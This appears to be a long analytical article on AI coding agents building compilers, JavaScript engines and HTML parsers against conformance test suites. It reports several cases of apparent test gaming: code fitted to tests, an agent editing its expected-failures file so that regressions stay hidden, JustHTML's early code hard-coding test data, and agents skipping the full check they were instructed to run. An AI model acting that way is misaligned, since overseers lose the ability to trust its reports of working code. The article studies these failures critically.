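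Regehr also slightly overstates the contrast. By Codex's descriptions, seven of the 11 bugs were in optimisation steps, though they broke basic rules of C. And the Csmith paper opens with a sign error in the version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1, which evaluated 1 > 255 as true when the 1 was signed and the 255 unsigned. Ubuntu's changes to GCC had caused the error. I still think Regehr is right on the main point, because one such error in a modified GCC is very different from 11 in a single compiler.

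Regehr's tests also leave out a lot of C. In 2011 Csmith did not generate strings, floating-point numbers, unions, recursion or function pointers, among other things. He has no doubt that the compiler has more bugs in the parts of C that the generators don't cover. He did not study Codex's repairs, so he can say that they seem to work but not whether they are good code.

He still considers the compiler impressive at some level and thinks many programmers could not write one this capable in six months. He quotes George Necula, who expected to spend two weeks on software for reading and analysing C but was still fixing bugs a year later.

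### Code fitted to the tests?

Chris Lattner, who created LLVM and its C compiler Clang, read the agents' code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) describes the compiler as a competent textbook implementation, like something a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project. The first major change to the code set out the basic architecture, which closely resembles LLVM's. He calls the compiler a real milestone because the agents kept a large system coherent, but he sees nothing new in its design.

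Lattner finds the mistakes more revealing, because several design choices seem aimed at passing tests. The optimiser reads the assembly text back in and changes it, when it should work on the compiler's intermediate form. The parser recovers poorly from errors. The compiler also appears to have built-in versions of whatever its tests need, instead of reading the system's header files, which declare standard functions such as `printf`. Lattner takes this last choice as a sign that the compiler will not generalise well beyond its test suite.

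Lattner's example of the headers is doubtful, because the compiler did read at least some system headers. *CCC vs GCC* reproduces the error messages from the project's first bug report, in which the "hello world" program from the compiler's own instructions failed to compile on fresh installations of Fedora and Ubuntu. The compiler read the system's `stdio.h` but stopped because it could not find `stddef.h`, a header that compilers normally supply themselves. The incident still supports Lattner's wider worry, since the program presumably compiled on the machines where the agents did their testing.

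The same tester compiled all 2,844 C files of an x86 version of Linux without an error, but could not link them into a working kernel. The linker reported about 40,000 missing references, which the tester blamed on faulty data in the compiler's object files. Carlini's build of the kernel did boot, so a difference between the two setups may explain the failure.

Other tests suggest that the agents learned C quite broadly. *investigating an llm generated c compiler*, whose author has written a book on the C standard, tried examples of the language's rarer features. The compiler handled complex numbers, awkward rules about where a name is valid, and oddities of the preprocessor, the stage that expands abbreviations before compilation. *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* used small handwritten programs to test floating-point arithmetic, function pointers and functions with a variable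 number of arguments, and the results matched GCC's. These programs test some features that Csmith leaves out, though a handful of tests can find only the most obvious faults.

This and Regehr's result make me doubt the strong form of Lattner's prediction. The agents' C compiler was more general than the test suites required, and their work was weakest where the tests probably gave them no feedback.

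### Invalid programs

A C compiler also has to report certain mistakes. An agent can't learn much about this from the torture tests, because they consist of programs that should compile, and a compiler can pass them all even if it also accepts invalid programs.

*Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* gave both compilers six faulty programs. GCC reported a problem in every one. The agents' compiler noticed a missing semicolon and an undeclared variable, but silently accepted the other four:

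- text assigned to an integer variable, as in `int x = "hello";`
- a call with three arguments to a function that takes two
- a function without a return type
- two definitions of the same global variable with different values

*Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* found the same weakness and attributes it to the training data, which consists mostly of code that compiles. That may be part of the cause, but the weakness is also easy to fix with tests, and the paper points to a free collection of tests for these rules that the agents could have used. Since programmers rely on the compiler to catch such mistakes, this gap alone makes it risky for everyday use.

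### Speed

The test suites did not measure the speed of the compiled programs, and the agents' compiler ignores the usual setting for how much to optimise. In *CCC vs GCC*, the compiled SQLite binary was byte-for-byte identical with optimisation off and on. *investigating an llm generated c compiler* reports that the compiler contains code for a standard optimisation that avoids calculating the same thing twice, but in a few tests the machine code showed no sign of it.

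The agents' compiler also makes poor use of registers (the processor's few fast storage slots) and repeatedly moves values to memory and back. To add two numbers already in registers, it first stores both in memory and then loads them again. GCC at its highest optimization setting uses one instruction to add them and one to return the result.

The size of the slowdown depends on the program. Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* timed a simulator of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, over 47 million steps. The other two rows come from *CCC vs GCC*.

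| Program | GCC, unoptimised | GCC, optimised (-O2) | Agents' compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine simulator | 0.42 s | 0.14 s | 0.38 s |
| Small test with 32 variables | 2.0 s | 0.2 s | 8.6 s |
| SQLite, 42 operations | 10.3 s | 6.1 s | 2 h 6 min |

The simulator is an exception to Carlini's statement that the compiler's code is less efficient than unoptimised GCC's. In the SQLite test, every query result was correct, but one query took 7,432 seconds, about 98% of the total time. Without it, the agents' version would have been roughly ten times slower than unoptimised GCC's.

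That query looks for rows in one table whose value does not appear in another. *CCC vs GCC* explains the delay by about a billion repeated steps, each several times slower than with GCC. This can't be the whole explanation, because making each step 12 times slower would make the query only 12 times slower, and it was 158,000 times slower. GCC's version also finished in 0.047 seconds, which is far too little time for a billion steps. The two versions of SQLite must have searched the table in different ways. CCC may have miscompiled the code that lets SQLite find a row quickly, leaving a slow search that still gives the right answer. A test that compares only the results would not detect such a bug.

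## A JavaScript engine built in six weeks against test262

In January 2026, Willison (2026) praised a basic browser renderer that one programmer and one agent had built in three days, using 20,000 lines of Rust. The project prompted Paulo Matos to try building a JavaScript engine in a similar way. He began on 27 January and had Claude Code write the engine, JSSE, also in Rust. By 9 March, JSSE passed all 98,426 scenarios in the main part of test262. A scenario is one test file run in either ordinary or strict mode.

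Matos gave his agent a single goal, a 100% pass rate on test262, whereas Carlini had combined several test suites with real software and, eventually, GCC. In the project's README, *jsse* (pmatos, 2026), he says that he did not touch a line of the code and that the agent even created the repository.

The agent wrote about 170,000 lines in 592 commits. Matos estimates that he spent about four hours on the project, or roughly six minutes a day. At public API prices, the tokens would have cost $4,619. That is less than a quarter of what Carlini's compiler cost, but JSSE only had to pass tests, while the compiler also had to build Linux.

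### One feature per session

The agent had copies of the JavaScript standard and test262 in its repository, and first wrote a plan based on both. It then added one feature per session, and every test that had passed before had to keep passing.

Matos asked the agent which feature would raise the pass rate most, and the agent then built it, so he did not need to know which features were missing. Test262 makes this question fairly easy to answer because its folders correspond to parts of the language, and counting the failures in each folder gives a first estimate.

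Matos found that long sessions, which fill the context window, went worse than fresh ones. Starting afresh had little downside here, because each session needed only the plan, the code and the failing tests for its one feature.

The longest unattended run, at 16 hours, looks like an exception. In it the agent built Temporal, JavaScript's new library for dates and times. The job was large but largely separate from the rest of the engine, and the standard defines the answers precisely. This line adds a month to 31 January:

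```js
Temporal.PlainDate.from("2026-01-31").add({ months: 1 })
```

February has no 31st, so by default the result is 28 February. A programmer can choose to get an error instead. Temporal has thousands of such rules, and test262 has thousands of tests for them, so an agent can work for many hours without needing a person to decide anything. The agent also had some help from ICU4X, an existing Rust library that provides JSSE's time zone support.

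### From 26% to 100%

Matos reports pass rates of 26%, 51%, 86%, 95% and finally 100%, and these are a poor guide to how much work remained at each point. The step from 51% to 86% covers about 34,000 scenarios and the last step only about 5,000, but many of the early failures had a common cause, and fixing it made thousands of tests pass at once.

In the most extreme case, one line caused about 11,000 tests to fail, more than a tenth of the suite. One line can affect so many tests because they share helper functions. One of these, `assert.throws`, checks that a piece of code throws the right type of error by looking at the error's `constructor` property. If an engine set this property incorrectly, to use an invented example, every test that uses the helper would fail, including tests of features that work. An agent that only counted failures by folder would seem to find dozens of broken features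 and might start rewriting them one by one. It would have to read the error messages to notice that they are all the same.

This also limits what we can learn about the agent from the speed of progress, because a ten-point jump may come from a week of work or from a single correction.

### The staging tests

Matos's 100% covers four folders: the core language, its built-in library, internationalisation, and the old features that browsers still need. Test262 also has a folder called `staging`, for contributions that its maintainers have not yet fully reviewed. The project's test script had been silently skipping these tests. They didn't appear as failures, so the agent had no reason to look for them.

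On 10 March, Matos ran JSSE on 101,234 scenarios, exactly the 98,426 in the main part plus 2,808 from staging. It failed 190. If the main part still passed in full, all 190 failures were in staging, and JSSE passed about 93% of the tests there. (A remark in the same README that JSSE fully passes the staging tests does not fit these numbers.)

This is a good score, and the closest the project comes to one on held-out tests, but the files were in the repository all along and the agent may have fixed some failures before 10 March. On the other hand, many staging tests are harder than average. Igalia (2025), which works on browser engines, describes how its compiler team looked for new test262 material in the private test suite of SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. The team expected tests written by engine developers to cover edge cases, and noted that several engines often get the same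 thing wrong.

By late March, JSSE passed 2,762 of the 2,808 staging scenarios. In the README, Matos attributes the remaining failures partly to tests that sometimes time out and partly to small inaccuracies in mathematical functions. The inaccuracies may not be faults. In a 2025 proposal to clean up the staging tests from SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, the contributor anba listed several kinds of test that test262 should remove because they check behaviour the standard does not define, including the accuracy of mathematical functions and the reading of dates in non-standard formats.

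The project also revealed apparent errors in test262. According to the README, one staging test conflicts with the standard over a function named `arguments` that is defined inside a block. JavaScript already uses that name for the list of values passed to a function, and the standard has special rules for what the name refers to after such a definition.

Errors like this are a problem for an agent aiming for a perfect score, because it can reach that score by making the engine wrong. JSSE still failed the disputed test in late March, which seems the better outcome. A nearly finished engine also helps find such errors, because when only a few dozen scenarios out of 100,000 fail, checking each one against the standard becomes practical.

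### Is JSSE more correct than V8?

On 10 March, Matos also ran his test script on two other programs, Boa and Node. Boa is an open-source JavaScript engine written in Rust by human programmers. Node is a widely used runtime built on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.

| Program | Scenarios run | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSSE | 101,234 | 101,044 | 99.81% |
| Boa 0.21 | 91,986 | 83,260 | 90.51% |
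| Node 25.8.0 | 91,187 | 79,201 | 86.86% |

The table makes Node look much worse than it is. Of its 11,986 failures, 8,980 were in tests of Temporal, which Node 25 did not yet include. Without those scenarios, its pass rate rises to about 96.3%. The script also skipped 799 scenarios because it could not run JavaScript modules through Node, and its basic support for multithreaded tests made some of them time out. JSSE ran over 9,000 more scenarios than the other two, so the percentages cover different sets of tests.

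An outside run gave a closer result. The programmer ivankra (2025), who maintains *JavaScript engines zoo*, a collection of engines with conformance and speed tests, measured JSSE at 99.5% and V8 at 99.1%. This run used a different selection of tests, so its figure for JSSE doesn't contradict Matos's 100%. The run also confirms that JSSE's high score doesn't depend on Matos's own script.

JSSE's 0.4-point lead over V8 is weak evidence of which engine is better. V8's developers have to weigh each failing test against speed, security and the many websites that rely on existing behaviour, while JSSE's agent only had to pass the tests. It is still striking that an engine with no human-written code scored so close to V8 on the official suite after six weeks.

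### Up to 703 times slower

JSSE was between 1.2 and 703 times slower than Node on the benchmarks that Matos published with the results in March.

Most of the gap comes from JSSE's design as a tree-walking interpreter, which runs a program directly from the parser's tree instead of turning it into bytecode first. Each time a loop runs `total = total + price`, JSSE visits the assignment, the addition and both variables, and works out what to do at each one. V8 compiles frequently run loops to machine code, which can do the same addition in a few instructions.

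The way JSSE runs generators is probably slow too. A generator is a function that pauses each time it produces a value and continues when the program asks for the next one. A tree-walking interpreter can't easily pause halfway through the tree. JSSE's solution, according to its README, is "replay-based execution", which normally means restarting the function and running it forward to the point where it stopped. A generator that produces 1,000 values would then need 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 steps, or about 500,000, instead of the 1,000 a better design needs. It still produces the right values, so it passes any test that checks only those. Matos's script also gave each test up to 120 seconds by default, and few test262 programs do enough work for an inefficient design to reach that limit.

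Matos had deliberately accepted the slowness, and in March he named bytecode as the obvious next step, with a possible speedup of 10 to 100 times. His method until then would never have led the agent to take that step. It selected features by how much they would raise the pass rate, and replacing the interpreter does not make any failing test pass. The replacement would also break thousands of tests until the new interpreter was nearly complete, which the rule against regressions forbids. An agent can add features to an existing design almost indefinitely under these rules, but a person has to decide to change the design.

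Matos postponed bytecode again, and he and the agent spent the next seven weeks making the existing interpreter faster, one issue at a time. By early May, JSSE ran 4.73 times faster on the same copy of test262 and the same machine. On 19 workloads from JetStream, a standard browser benchmark, the average speedup was 1.92 times. Seven more that used to time out or stop with an error now ran to the end.

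The gain on test262 is probably larger because its programs are so short. Much of the time goes into starting the engine and setting up the built-in library, so a faster start helps every test. JetStream puts more weight on longer programs, though its publisher, BrowserBench, says the current version also measures how quickly an engine reads and first runs larger pieces of code. If the slowest of the March benchmarks ran 1.92 times as fast, it would still take about 366 times as long as in Node.

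The faster test run also lets the agent check the whole suite more often. In March, a full run took 15 to 20 minutes with 64 tests running at once. At the new speed, a 20-minute run would take a little over four minutes.

The seven workloads that failed before show that an engine can pass every test in the main part of test262 and still be unable to run some ordinary programs. Some may have run too slowly. The engine may also lack some features. A later version of the *jsse* README describes JSSE's formatting of dates and numbers for different languages as partial, even though the engine passes every internationalisation test. Either the description is out of date or the tests don't check everything.

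### An engine in Go, with more supervision

Ian Grunert built an engine called Gojiscript with Claude Code at about the same time, and describes it in *writing a js engine using claude code* (2026). The project took two months with Claude Opus 4.6. The engine has about 58,000 lines of Go and also uses a regular-expression library written in C for QuickJS, a small existing engine. Unlike JSSE, Gojiscript compiles programs to bytecode.

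Grunert used existing engines as oracles in addition to test262, so the agent could write a small program of its own and see what another engine did with it. For example, it could run this:

```js
console.log([1, , 3].indexOf(undefined));
```

The array has a gap at position 1. `indexOf` skips gaps, so a correct engine prints −1 when searching for `undefined`, even though reading the gap gives `undefined`. The agent can save that answer as a new test for its own engine. It also got ideas for how to implement features from the existing engines' source code.

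To prevent regressions, Grunert kept a text file of tests he expected to fail. When a listed test began to pass, the test runner could remove it from the file, and any later failure counted as a regression. The agent occasionally got confused and edited the file itself. This is a serious weakness, because adding a broken test to the list hides the regression. Grunert suggests keeping the file somewhere the agent can't change it.

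Test262 had 52,861 files, of which he skipped 7,774, mostly because they test Temporal or internationalisation. Gojiscript passed 43,895 of the other 45,087, which is 97% of the files he didn't skip and 83% of the full suite.

| What the pass rate covers | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| All files, with skipped ones counted as failures | 83.0% |
| The files he chose to run | 97.4% |
| The same files, with 728 that QuickJS also fails counted as passes | 99.0% |

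The last row shows the figure Grunert gives for parity with QuickJS. Leaving out the 728 files, which would be more usual, gives almost the same result. As with JSSE, the staging tests were the weakest, at 88.1% by the method in the last row.

Grunert was far more involved than Matos. He managed the work on a Trello board, a web page where users drag cards between columns. When he moved a card to one column, an agent wrote a plan, which he could send back with comments. When he moved it to the next, a fresh agent carried out the plan, and he reviewed the code before accepting it. He could usually keep two to five agents busy, limited by how fast he could read. Like Matos, he found fresh sessions useful, and he often started a new card for an improvement instead of continuing in the old session. He also tried to fit each task into one context window.

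He thinks the reviews were worth the time because he often found a simpler solution than the model's first idea. The test suite could not have shown that a simpler solution was needed, since clumsy and neat solutions pass the same tests. JSSE has almost three times as many lines, but this is weak evidence for his view because JSSE also includes Temporal and internationalisation, and Rust and Go programs differ in length anyway.

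Grunert still calls Gojiscript quite slow, even after the reviews, though he did enough performance work to shorten the test262 runs and get a few V8 benchmarks to finish. He also had an agent try to replace the C regular-expression library, but it made little progress, which he blames on having given it too few guardrails.

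## JavaScript engines built in eight hours under controlled scoring

Matos and Grunert each built one engine in their own way and chose which tests to count. *js262-faceoff* (Seconds_0, 2026) gave several models the same brief, eight hours to write a JavaScript engine in C, and another hour to finish it. It then ran every engine on the same 91,280 test262 cases, where a case is one test file run in one mode. The best engine passed 97.7% of them. JSSE took six weeks to pass all of a slightly larger set.

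Seconds_0, a pseudonymous author, published the study in June 2026. Claude helped run the scoring system and write the paper. The competing agents got no human help after their first prompt.

### The brief

The agents could use only C and its standard libraries. They could consult the JavaScript standard, the tests and MDN, a reference site for web developers. They were not allowed to read or adapt the code of any existing engine, or to write code that recognised particular tests. To enforce these rules, Seconds_0 checked which libraries each engine used and audited the agents' transcripts, though not exhaustively.

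Averick (2026) notes in *What runs your JavaScript?* that the JavaScript engines zoo lists more than a hundred engines. The models' training data therefore probably covered this kind of program well, as with Carlini's compiler.

Until the time ran out, a script restarted each agent whenever it stopped and cut off any turn longer than 45 minutes. The Claude agents began every turn in a fresh session, while GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex and resumed its previous session. The Claude models are therefore fairly easy to compare with one another, but any comparison with GPT-5.5 also reflects differences between the two harnesses.

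The agents could measure their progress on samples of test262. The prompt recommended running 500 cases, one at a time, because larger runs had used about 7 of the machine's 8 gigabytes of memory and crashed it.

### Passing 79% by doing nothing

An early version of the scoring program gave about 79% to a program that ran no JavaScript and exited normally.

A program that never reads the test file passed most of test262 because most of the tests only require that no error occurs. It failed only the tests that expect an error and the asynchronous tests, which have to print a message when they finish.

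The same weakness could also inflate a real engine's score. If an engine silently stopped halfway through a test, the assertions it never reached would count as passed. Under the original rules, a score of 80% would therefore have been almost no evidence that an engine worked correctly.

Seconds_0 solved this by adding a line to the end of each test that prints a random code. With an invented code, a very short test would look like this:

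```js
assert.sameValue(1 + 1, 2);
print("Test262Sentinel:k7f2q9");
```

An ordinary test now counts as passed only if the code appears in the output, which normally means the engine ran the program to the end. The do-nothing program's score fell to zero.

An engine could still cheat by finding the code in the text and printing it without running anything. The scoring program therefore added the same line to tests that expect an error, so an engine that prints every code it finds fails those tests. Test262 normally identifies them in the comment at the top of the file, so the scoring program replaced the comment with blank lines and gave the files random names to prevent engines from singling them out.

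But only a small minority of tests expect an error, so a cheating engine could still collect most of the points. For each scoring run, Seconds_0 generated 40 extra programs containing random numbers, kept them off the agents' machines, and calculated the right answers separately. An engine that only copies codes would get none of them right. The extra programs did not count towards the score. No engine combined a high score with wrong answers on them, which would have exposed a cheat.

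The last repair addressed memory errors, because a C program can read past the end of an array and still give the right answer if the data there happens to be harmless. Each agent had to supply a second build of its engine with checks that stop it when it misuses memory. The official score counts the test cases this build passes.

These repairs could also have changed the scores of legitimate engines. To check, Seconds_0 scored QuickJS-NG, an actively maintained offshoot of QuickJS, with and without most of them, and the score changed by less than 0.1%. The scoring is more lenient than test262 in one respect. Nearly all the tests that expect an error require a syntax error before the program starts, but the scoring program checked only the type of error, so an engine could run half of a faulty program before reporting the error and still pass.

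The paper is inconsistent about whether the agents could see the scoring program. According to the introduction, they never saw it, but the method sections describe its source code as being on every machine, and the prompts in the appendix include instructions to run it, so the agents almost certainly could see it. Only the random codes and the 40 extra programs stayed secret. The agents had all 91,280 cases from the start, so these were not held-out tests.

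The repairs make it hard to copy answers, but a model that has memorised the tests still knows which parts of JavaScript it can safely neglect. Seconds_0's argument that memorisation doesn't help, since the model still has to implement the language, is therefore too strong.

### What the agents built

| Engine | Cases passed | Lines of C | Commits | Failures only with memory checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
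| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 30,043 | 37 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.9% | 19,901 | 103 | 38 |
| QuickJS-NG, for comparison | 86.2% | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.1% | 15,683 | 149 | 281 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.7% | 10,777 | 282 | 856 |

Fable 5 is a newer model than the other three and ran a few days after them, under the same rules.

QuickJS-NG is a better engine than its place in the table suggests. About 10% of the cases, roughly 9,206, test Temporal, which the engine's own test runs skip, according to QuickJS-ng's *Test262 Compliance*. If QuickJS-NG failed all of these, it passed about 96% of the rest. Fable 5's engine passed at least 97.4% of the rest, even if all its failures were outside Temporal. Its lead over QuickJS-NG without Temporal is therefore between 1.5 and 4 points, rather than 11.5, and Opus 4.8's smaller lead may disappear.

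Temporal has a similar effect on XS, a mature engine for small devices. Moddable's *XS Conformance* reports that XS passes 98.88% of the language tests but only 88.94% of the built-in library tests, and names Temporal as a main cause. Developers of a small engine may well leave out such a large library, but Temporal was worth a tenth of the agents' score.

The 91,280 cases also leave out internationalisation, the old features that browsers still need, and the staging tests. Seconds_0 does not claim that any of the engines is ready for real use, and notes that QuickJS-NG's developers also care about speed, small size and ease of embedding.

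Fable 5 produced the fewest output tokens of the Claude models, 4.9 million over nine long turns, while Opus 4.8 produced 30.3 million over 215 turns. About five hours in, Fable 5 measured its own pass rate at 84%, and by the end it was fixing how its engine handled obscure rules for setting dates. The number of commits is a poor sign of progress, since GPT-5.5 made the most and scored the lowest of the four agents.

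The two best engines consist of 27 and 31 files, while Opus 4.7 used two files and GPT-5.5 used a single file of nearly 11,000 lines. A file that long is awkward for an agent with a limited context window, but the weaker models might have scored badly with any layout.

Eight hours is a nominal figure. The operator's API credit ran out 48 minutes into the first attempts by the two Opus models, and both started again from scratch. The commits from their second attempts span about ten hours. GPT-5.5 made a steady 15 to 20 commits an hour for about sixteen hours. Seconds_0 warns that such spans include interruptions and resumed runs, but these do not easily explain such a steady pace. Extra time would only have helped GPT-5.5, so it cannot account for its low score.

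Seconds_0 also ran two of the models at maximum effort with instructions to divide the work among parallel sub-agents. Opus 4.8 rose from 88.9% to 92.8%, and Fable 5 fell from 97.7% to 96.8%. With only one run of each, Fable 5's drop of less than a point could easily be chance.

### Wrong answers on ordinary programs

GPT-5.5's engine passed 45.7% of the cases but printed wrong results for all six of the ordinary programs that Seconds_0 used to compare the engines' speed. These programs did tasks such as sorting, calculating Fibonacci numbers and handling JSON, a common text format for data. The engine ran all six to the end without crashing or reporting an error. The Claude engines with published results got all six right, but those results do not include the default Opus 4.7 engine.

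Each of the six programs combined many features and printed a checksum that a single wrong value would change. The engine ran 37 of the 40 secret programs correctly, so it could do simple calculations. The paper does not identify the bugs, and all six failures might have a single cause, such as a fault in an operation that every checksum uses.

Calling GPT-5.5's engine nearly half finished would be a mistake, because it can give users wrong numbers that they might believe. When an engine merely lacks features, the user gets an error message and knows that something is missing.

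### No passing test may break

In the next round, eight agents started from Fable 5's finished engine and had six and a half hours to fix as many as possible of its 1,865 remaining failures, not counting 224 that require several threads. Seconds_0 disqualified any run that broke more than one previously passing test, a threshold that allowed for unreliable tests and eliminated five of the eight runs. In the table, "parallel" marks the runs with sub-agents, and the last column gives the worse result of the two builds.

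| Agent | Failures fixed | Cases broken |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, parallel | 1,243 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 1,170 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,003 | 4 |
| Opus 4.7, parallel | 1,000 | 128 |
| Opus 4.8 | 935 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 913 | 100 |
| Opus 4.7 | 873 | 28 |
| Opus 4.8, parallel | 778 | 8 |

All five disqualified agents had relied on samples, although their instructions told them to check the complete suite before finishing. The complete check took about an hour, but the harness ended every turn after 45 minutes, so a check run within a turn was cut off before it finished, as happened to Opus 4.8. The parallel Fable 5 run started the check as a separate process that continued after the turn ended. The agent fixed two regressions that the check revealed, and this run won the round.

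Seconds_0 treats the result as a test of following instructions and writes that obedience fully predicted which runs scored. The paper's own records contradict this, because only the winner completed the full check. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in the ordinary harness also scored, but they had relied on less complete checks and happened not to have broken anything. Opus 4.8 did at least edit, test and commit one change at a time, so it had tested the code it submitted.

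A random sample of 3,000 cases, about 3.3% of the suite, would miss all four of GPT-5.5's regressions about 87% of the time. It would miss all 128 of the parallel Opus 4.7 run's regressions only about 1% of the time, yet that agent found nothing wrong in its final sample. This is probably because the sampling script chose the same evenly spaced cases every time for a given sample size, so running it again checked nothing new. The parallel Opus 4.8 run passed sixteen of these checks in a row while its engine contained the same broken cases. Carlini's agents also used fixed samples, but each agent had a different one.

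The parallel Opus 4.8 run also shows how regressions get in. Its sub-agents worked on separate copies of the code, and the coordinating agent transferred their changes to the main version by hand, in three commits within nine minutes. One safety check was lost in the transfer. Another change allowed a month number to point past the end of a twelve-entry table. The ordinary build kept running when this happened, while the build with memory checks stopped, which is why six cases broke in the ordinary build and eight in the checked one.

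### A speed race, run twice

In the fourth round, Seconds_0 scored speed instead of conformance. The same eight configurations had four and a half hours to speed up the previous round's winning engine, which passed 99.1% of the conformance cases, and they were not allowed to break any case it passed. The score was the average speedup across seven kinds of program, measured on examples the agents had not seen.

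The winner made the engine 4.79 times as fast, and six of the eight runs broke nothing. The agents could evidently improve speed a good deal once the harness measured it. Seconds_0 had also made the samples random and supplied a script for running the complete check in the background. Even so, only three runs, not including the winner, completed a clean full check before the official verdict.

Seconds_0 then repeated the race on wiped machines with the same engine, brief and time limit. The two Fable 5 runs received a different system prompt (the model's standing instructions). For the other six, the only deliberate change was a slightly newer version of Claude Code, which GPT-5.5 and Gemini do not use.

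| Agent | Speedup, first race | Speedup, second race |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 5.11 (disqualified) | 2.76 (disqualified) |
| Opus 4.8, parallel | 4.79 | 4.56 (disqualified) |
| Opus 4.7, parallel | 4.33 (disqualified) | 4.23 (disqualified) |
| Opus 4.8 | 4.20 | 3.41 |
| Fable 5 | 3.94 | 3.15 |
| Fable 5, parallel | 3.80 | 5.19 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 2.66 | 2.34 (disqualified) |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.38 | 1.27 |

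Opus 4.7 had the fastest engine in the first race and the sixth fastest in the second. The parallel Fable 5 run improved enough to win the second race. Its new prompt may have helped, but the other Fable 5 run had the same new prompt and did worse than before. All six remaining agents produced slower engines than in the first race, and nobody has identified why. Results changed so much between races that a single race cannot establish which of two similar agents is better.

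The winner of the first race used the same strategy in the second, checking only samples both times, but lost everything because of one test file, which counts as two cases. The file matches emoji with a very large regular expression, and after a change to how the engine stored its progress, the faster build stopped processing the expression as too complex. The agent then sampled about 12,500 cases, which had only about a one-in-four chance of including either broken case.

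These repeats measured speed, and the eight-hour builds have not been repeated, so pass rates could vary more or less than speed did. The 43-point gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is probably too big to be chance, but the order of engines that finished a few points apart is much less certain.

### Newer models

No later study seems to have had newer models attempt the same eight-hour build. *FrontierCS 2* (October 2026), a benchmark, uses stricter secrecy on different tasks. Its creators took the code that accompanies research papers, deleted each paper's own contribution, and asked agents to match what had been there. Agents can submit work for scoring during a run, but the scoring program, the held-out tests and the original solution all stay private. Claude Opus 5.5 came first among 12 models, passing 58% of its runs. No other model passed half of its runs, and 16 of the 48 tasks went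 unsolved. The tasks are too different for a comparison with Fable 5's 97.7%, and here too each model had only one run per task.

*AI is building me a web browser* (Rašić, 2026) describes a newer JavaScript engine, part of a browser that Claude, mainly Opus 5.5, has been writing in Rust since early October. The only goal is to make a list of websites work, not to pass a conformance suite. To check its work, the agent writes small tests, runs them in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, and copies the behaviour it sees. On a BBC page, all 2,745 elements were within two pixels of their positions in Chromium. After seven weeks, Rašić was using the browser for everyday reading, though it still had trouble with complex JavaScript applications.

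In the first days of that project, several sub-agents worked in parallel, edited the same files and used many tokens resolving the conflicts. Rašić then restricted the work to one agent and one feature at a time, and the project has gone smoothly since. Fable 5 also did slightly better without parallel sub-agents when building an engine from scratch, but Opus 4.8 did better with them.

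## Two ports checked against an existing implementation: an HTML parser and a JavaScript front end

An agent porting a program can read the old version's source code and run it to check that the new version gives the same output. In late 2025 four programmers used agents to write HTML parsers. The agents had a thorough test suite and, either from the start or later on, someone else's parser to read. In February 2026 Andreas Kling used agents to port part of Ladybird's JavaScript engine, and he compared the port's output with the original's at every step.

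### Tests in plain text

An HTML parser turns the text of a web page into a tree of elements. Invalid pages cause most of the difficulty. As Willison (2025), in *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*, explains, the HTML5 standard specifies exactly what a parser must do with them, so all browsers can treat them alike. A suite called html5lib-tests checks this. html5rw's *HTML5 Parser Test Suite* reproduces many of its tests. This is one of them with the text and the error messages changed:

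```
#data
<a>red<p>green</a>blue</p>
#errors
no doctype at the start
link closed inside the paragraph
#document
| <html>
|   <head>
|   <body>
|     <a>
|       "red"
|     <p>
|       <a>
|         "green"
|       "blue"
```

The link (`<a>`) starts before the paragraph (`<p>`) and ends inside it. Elements in a tree can't overlap, so the parser has to split the link in two. "Red" and "green" each end up in their own link, and "blue" is ordinary text. The lines after `#document` give the expected tree, indented by two spaces per level. According to the format's description, *Tree Construction Tests*, the number of errors has to be right but their wording doesn't matter.

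The file doesn't depend on any programming language. To use it, an agent writes a short script that passes the text after `#data` to the new parser, prints the tree in the file's format and compares it with the tree in the file. Chromium's source code includes a script that turns the HTML tests into web pages the browser can load. Test262's files are JavaScript programs, so an engine has to run a fair amount of the language before it can use them.

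The projects give totals between about 8,500 and 9,200, presumably because they count and skip different tests. About three-quarters of the tests check only the tokenizer, the first stage of the parser, which splits the text into tags and other pieces. Roughly 1,800 check the finished tree.

### Two months on JustHTML

Emil Stenström spent a couple of months of spare time writing JustHTML, an HTML parser in Python, with coding agents. *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents* (Stenström, 2025) reports that the parser passed less than 1% of the tests when he first connected the suite. After it reached about 30%, he asked the agent to reorganise the code so that each HTML tag had its own handler, and the parser eventually reached 100%. But it was three times slower than html5lib, a Python parser that already had a reputation for being slow and whose developers started the suite.

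Stenström then came across html5ever, a fast Rust parser from the Servo browser engine, and nearly deleted his project. Instead he threw away the code and told the agent to port html5ever's logic to Python. The agent started again from below 1% on the same tests and worked up to 100%, which he found tedious. He doesn't say how long each attempt took, so we can't tell how much html5ever helped. A later post, *JustHTML*, adds that the agent began with html5ever's structure but wrote much of the code by trial and error against the tests.

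The first versions also contained nested conditions that exactly mirrored some of the test data. Stenström found them by looking at the code and calls this cheating. He has seen no sign of it in later versions.

Near the end, Stenström measured which lines of the parser ran during the tests and had the agent delete the rest. This cut the tree-building code from 786 lines to 453 and made the parser faster, but it could also remove any HTML behaviour that no test required. Stenström worried that he had removed too much, so the agent wrote a fuzzer, a program that generates random broken pages, and some of those pages crashed the parser. After repairs, the parser handled 3 million pages without crashing.

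A fuzzer like this finds crashes but not wrong parse trees, which differential testing against a second parser could have found. The obvious candidate was html5lib, which he calls the reference implementation, but it passes only 88% of the suite. An agent that treated html5lib's output as correct would have copied its mistakes, so the suite was the more reliable check in this case.

### Eight prompts and a Christmas tree

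On 14 December 2025, Willison used OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.2, to port JustHTML to JavaScript. The agent first read the Python code and wrote a plan. Willison added an early step to build a version that could parse one simple, valid page. When that worked, he told the agent to do the rest and went out while it worked.

The port took about four and a half hours and eight prompts. One prompt was "Keep going", sent after Codex paused because his subscription's token allowance had run out. The agent wrote 9,000 lines in 43 commits, using tokens that would have cost $29.41 at public API rates. The port passed all the tests except 13 that involve scripts, which were skipped.

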